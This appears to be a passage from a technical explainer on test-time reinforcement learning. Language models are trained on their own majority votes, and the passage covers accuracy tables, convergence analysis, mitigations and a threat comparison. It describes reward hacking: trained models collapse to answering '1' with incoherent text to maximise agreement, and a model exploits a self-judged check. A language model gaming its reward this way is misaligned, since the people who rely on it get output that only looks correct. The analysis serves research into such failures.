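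The limit exists because all the responses with the winning answer tie for first place, so it doesn't depend on avoiding a reward model. The earlier pass/fail scorer, which passes 34% of responses, also creates ties, so its divergence levels off at −log 0.34, or 1.08 nats. Choosing at random from the top tenth of scores gives a limit of log 10, or 2.30 nats.

### Training a model on its own votes

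All of this assumes that the generator stays fixed. In test-time reinforcement learning, the generator is trained on the votes. Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn a reward more likely. The method that Zuo and colleagues propose uses the test questions themselves, without their answers:

1. Draw 64 responses to each question.
2. Treat the most common answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response that matches the label and 0 to the others.
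4. Update the model on 32 of the responses, then repeat with the updated model.

Single-sample accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
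| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large on mathematics but small or absent on GPQA's science questions. On AMC, a single response from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points more accurate than a 16-sample vote by the original model. Shafayat and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time, found more limited gains when they compared votes before and after training.

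Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish and format answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of middle difficulty (36.3%), which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

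A later experiment also suggests that the gains don't depend entirely on correct labels. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong. Its accuracy on other competition problems still improved.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, the "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the vote initially gave the correct label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong label still gives the right reward, 0, to every wrong response that doesn't match it. If 17% of the responses match a wrong label and 5% are correct, the other 78% get the right reward.

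That figure makes the signal look better than it is. On such a question, only wrong responses earn a reward and correct ones get nothing, so training still favours the wrong answer. As that answer becomes more common, reward accuracy also falls, to at most 10% once the answer makes up 90% of responses.

### Where the training leads

He and colleagues analyse this process with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If each round of training reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the probability of a majority answer that started at 0.40 would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

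They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to responses that give the initial majority answer. Voting has the same limit when the system returns a random response with the winning answer. The divergence from the original model on that question is therefore again −log p. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly concludes that training drives the probability of the most likely output to 1, even if that output is wrong.

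By this analysis, training on votes would change the output no more than voting does. But the proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, and it treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can change its answers to others. These changes may help, which could explain how a trained model beats the original model's majority vote, but they can also do much more damage than voting.

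### Collapse to one answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses per question and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. With two of their three training sets, rewards based on votes worked about as well as rewards based on correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy with vote-based rewards peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with correct answers continued to improve the model.

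After 1,200 updates, the model was answering every question with a 1 surrounded by incoherent text. This earns the maximum reward because all the responses agree. Consistently correct answers would earn the same reward, but the model would have to solve the problems to produce them.

The bound for voting doesn't apply here, because 1 wasn't the original mode on most questions. If the original model answered 1 with probability 0.01 on some question, a model that always answers 1 diverges from it by at least 4.6 nats on that question. Shafayat and colleagues measured a sharp rise in divergence as accuracy collapsed.

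Later experiments by He and colleagues, including Zuo, showed that this wasn't peculiar to one setup. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence and tuned the settings for each. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The majority-vote reward was among the slowest to degrade, so it seems more robust than some alternatives, such as rewarding the model for high-probability text.

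Over 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's samples soon agree on every problem, so all responses get the same reward and there is little left to reinforce. With a large set, they suggest, the model keeps getting questions on which its samples disagree, and it can easily raise the reward by giving the same answer to everything. The stability that Zuo and colleagues saw on small test sets is therefore weak evidence that training on large ones would be stable.

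### Damage that the average hides

Accuracy can fall on individual questions without collapsing overall. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through training with three models. They classified 21.6% of problems as degraded and 0.7% as learned.

This comparison is uneven because "learned" covers only problems the model couldn't solve at first, while "degraded" covers problems it could solve but became less accurate on. The counts also don't show how much accuracy changed on each problem. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though 53.8% of the problems counted as degraded.

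The problems that this model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on are better evidence of harm. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time, but by the final third it almost never did. Voting with the original model would have solved many of them. The convergence proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same during training, but here it changed.

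Such damage can't be detected from how often the samples agree. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers, using Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The share of responses that gave the majority answer rose faster when the model was trained on votes, but there was no matching gain in accuracy.

### Attempts to prevent it

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

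- They stopped training at the peak, using correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems to find it. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time.
- They took all the labels from votes by the original model. Training became much more stable and performed about as well, because the model could no longer change its own labels.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how often the original model solved them or agreed with itself. Accuracy didn't collapse within three passes over the data.

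Taking labels from the original model stops the model in training from changing its own targets, but it doesn't correct answers that were wrong at the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors from those caused by drawing too few samples. The original errors generally can't be found without outside information. The paper's method addresses only the sampling errors, by updating the model more cautiously when a vote is split. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

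Lin and colleagues propose a method that tracks changes in the majority answer. While the majority is unstable, the method reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates once the votes on a contested question settle on one answer. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was higher than with ordinary training on votes, rising from 24.1% to 29.2% with Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% with Qwen3-4B. The method can't distinguish a correct minority from a wrong one, so it mainly delays the choice between them.

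According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, another method, Co-Rewarding, also checks agreement across related questions and uses a teacher model that changes slowly. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods in this area still rely on how often the model gives an answer. These methods can make frequency a steadier signal, but they don't add independent evidence that the answer is correct.

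The model's starting knowledge also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested rewards derived from a model's own outputs. Qwen models, which had seen much more mathematics in training, improved on new mathematics and science problems, while Llama models didn't. Llama-3.2-3B began to improve after further training on mathematical text and worked solutions.

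He and colleagues favour checks that don't depend on the model's preferences, such as running code or verifying a proof. In a small test, the model judged its own solutions to Countdown, an easily checked puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The reward's accuracy dropped after about 200 updates as the model tried to exploit the check, then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The main comparison was with a reward for confidence, so the test doesn't show how the check compares with a vote.

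### Three different threats

Whether a vote is robust depends on the source of the error:

| Threat | Majority voting | Reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental scorer error | Unaffected | Can return the overrated response |
| Systematic generator error | Returns the common mistake | Can recover if the scorer rejects that mistake |
| Generator trained on votes | Agreement becomes unreliable | Can recover while some responses are still correct |
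| Generator trained on the scorer | Can return an overrated answer that has become common | High scores become unreliable |

An accidental scorer error is a fault in the reward model that the generator has not learned to exploit. It can affect reranking and, to a lesser extent, rules that combine scores with votes. The claim that majority voting is robust holds fully here, because a plain vote does not use the reward model.

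A majority vote can fail without anyone exploiting it if the model makes a systematic error, meaning that it gives a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

The last two rows describe a generator optimized against the selection rule. This training can undermine both rules, even the one not used as the reward. In the earlier example with rare errors, 1% of responses are wrong but score 1, while the correct half score 0.99. With the kind of penalty that He and colleagues analyse, training to the optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. With β = 0.002, those high-scoring wrong responses would rise from 1% to about 75%. If they all gave the same answer, voting would return it, even though voting uses no reward model.

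If training the generator on votes has made the correct answer rare, a separately trained reward model may still find it among the samples. It can't do so once the generator answers 1 to every question, unless the correct answer is 1.
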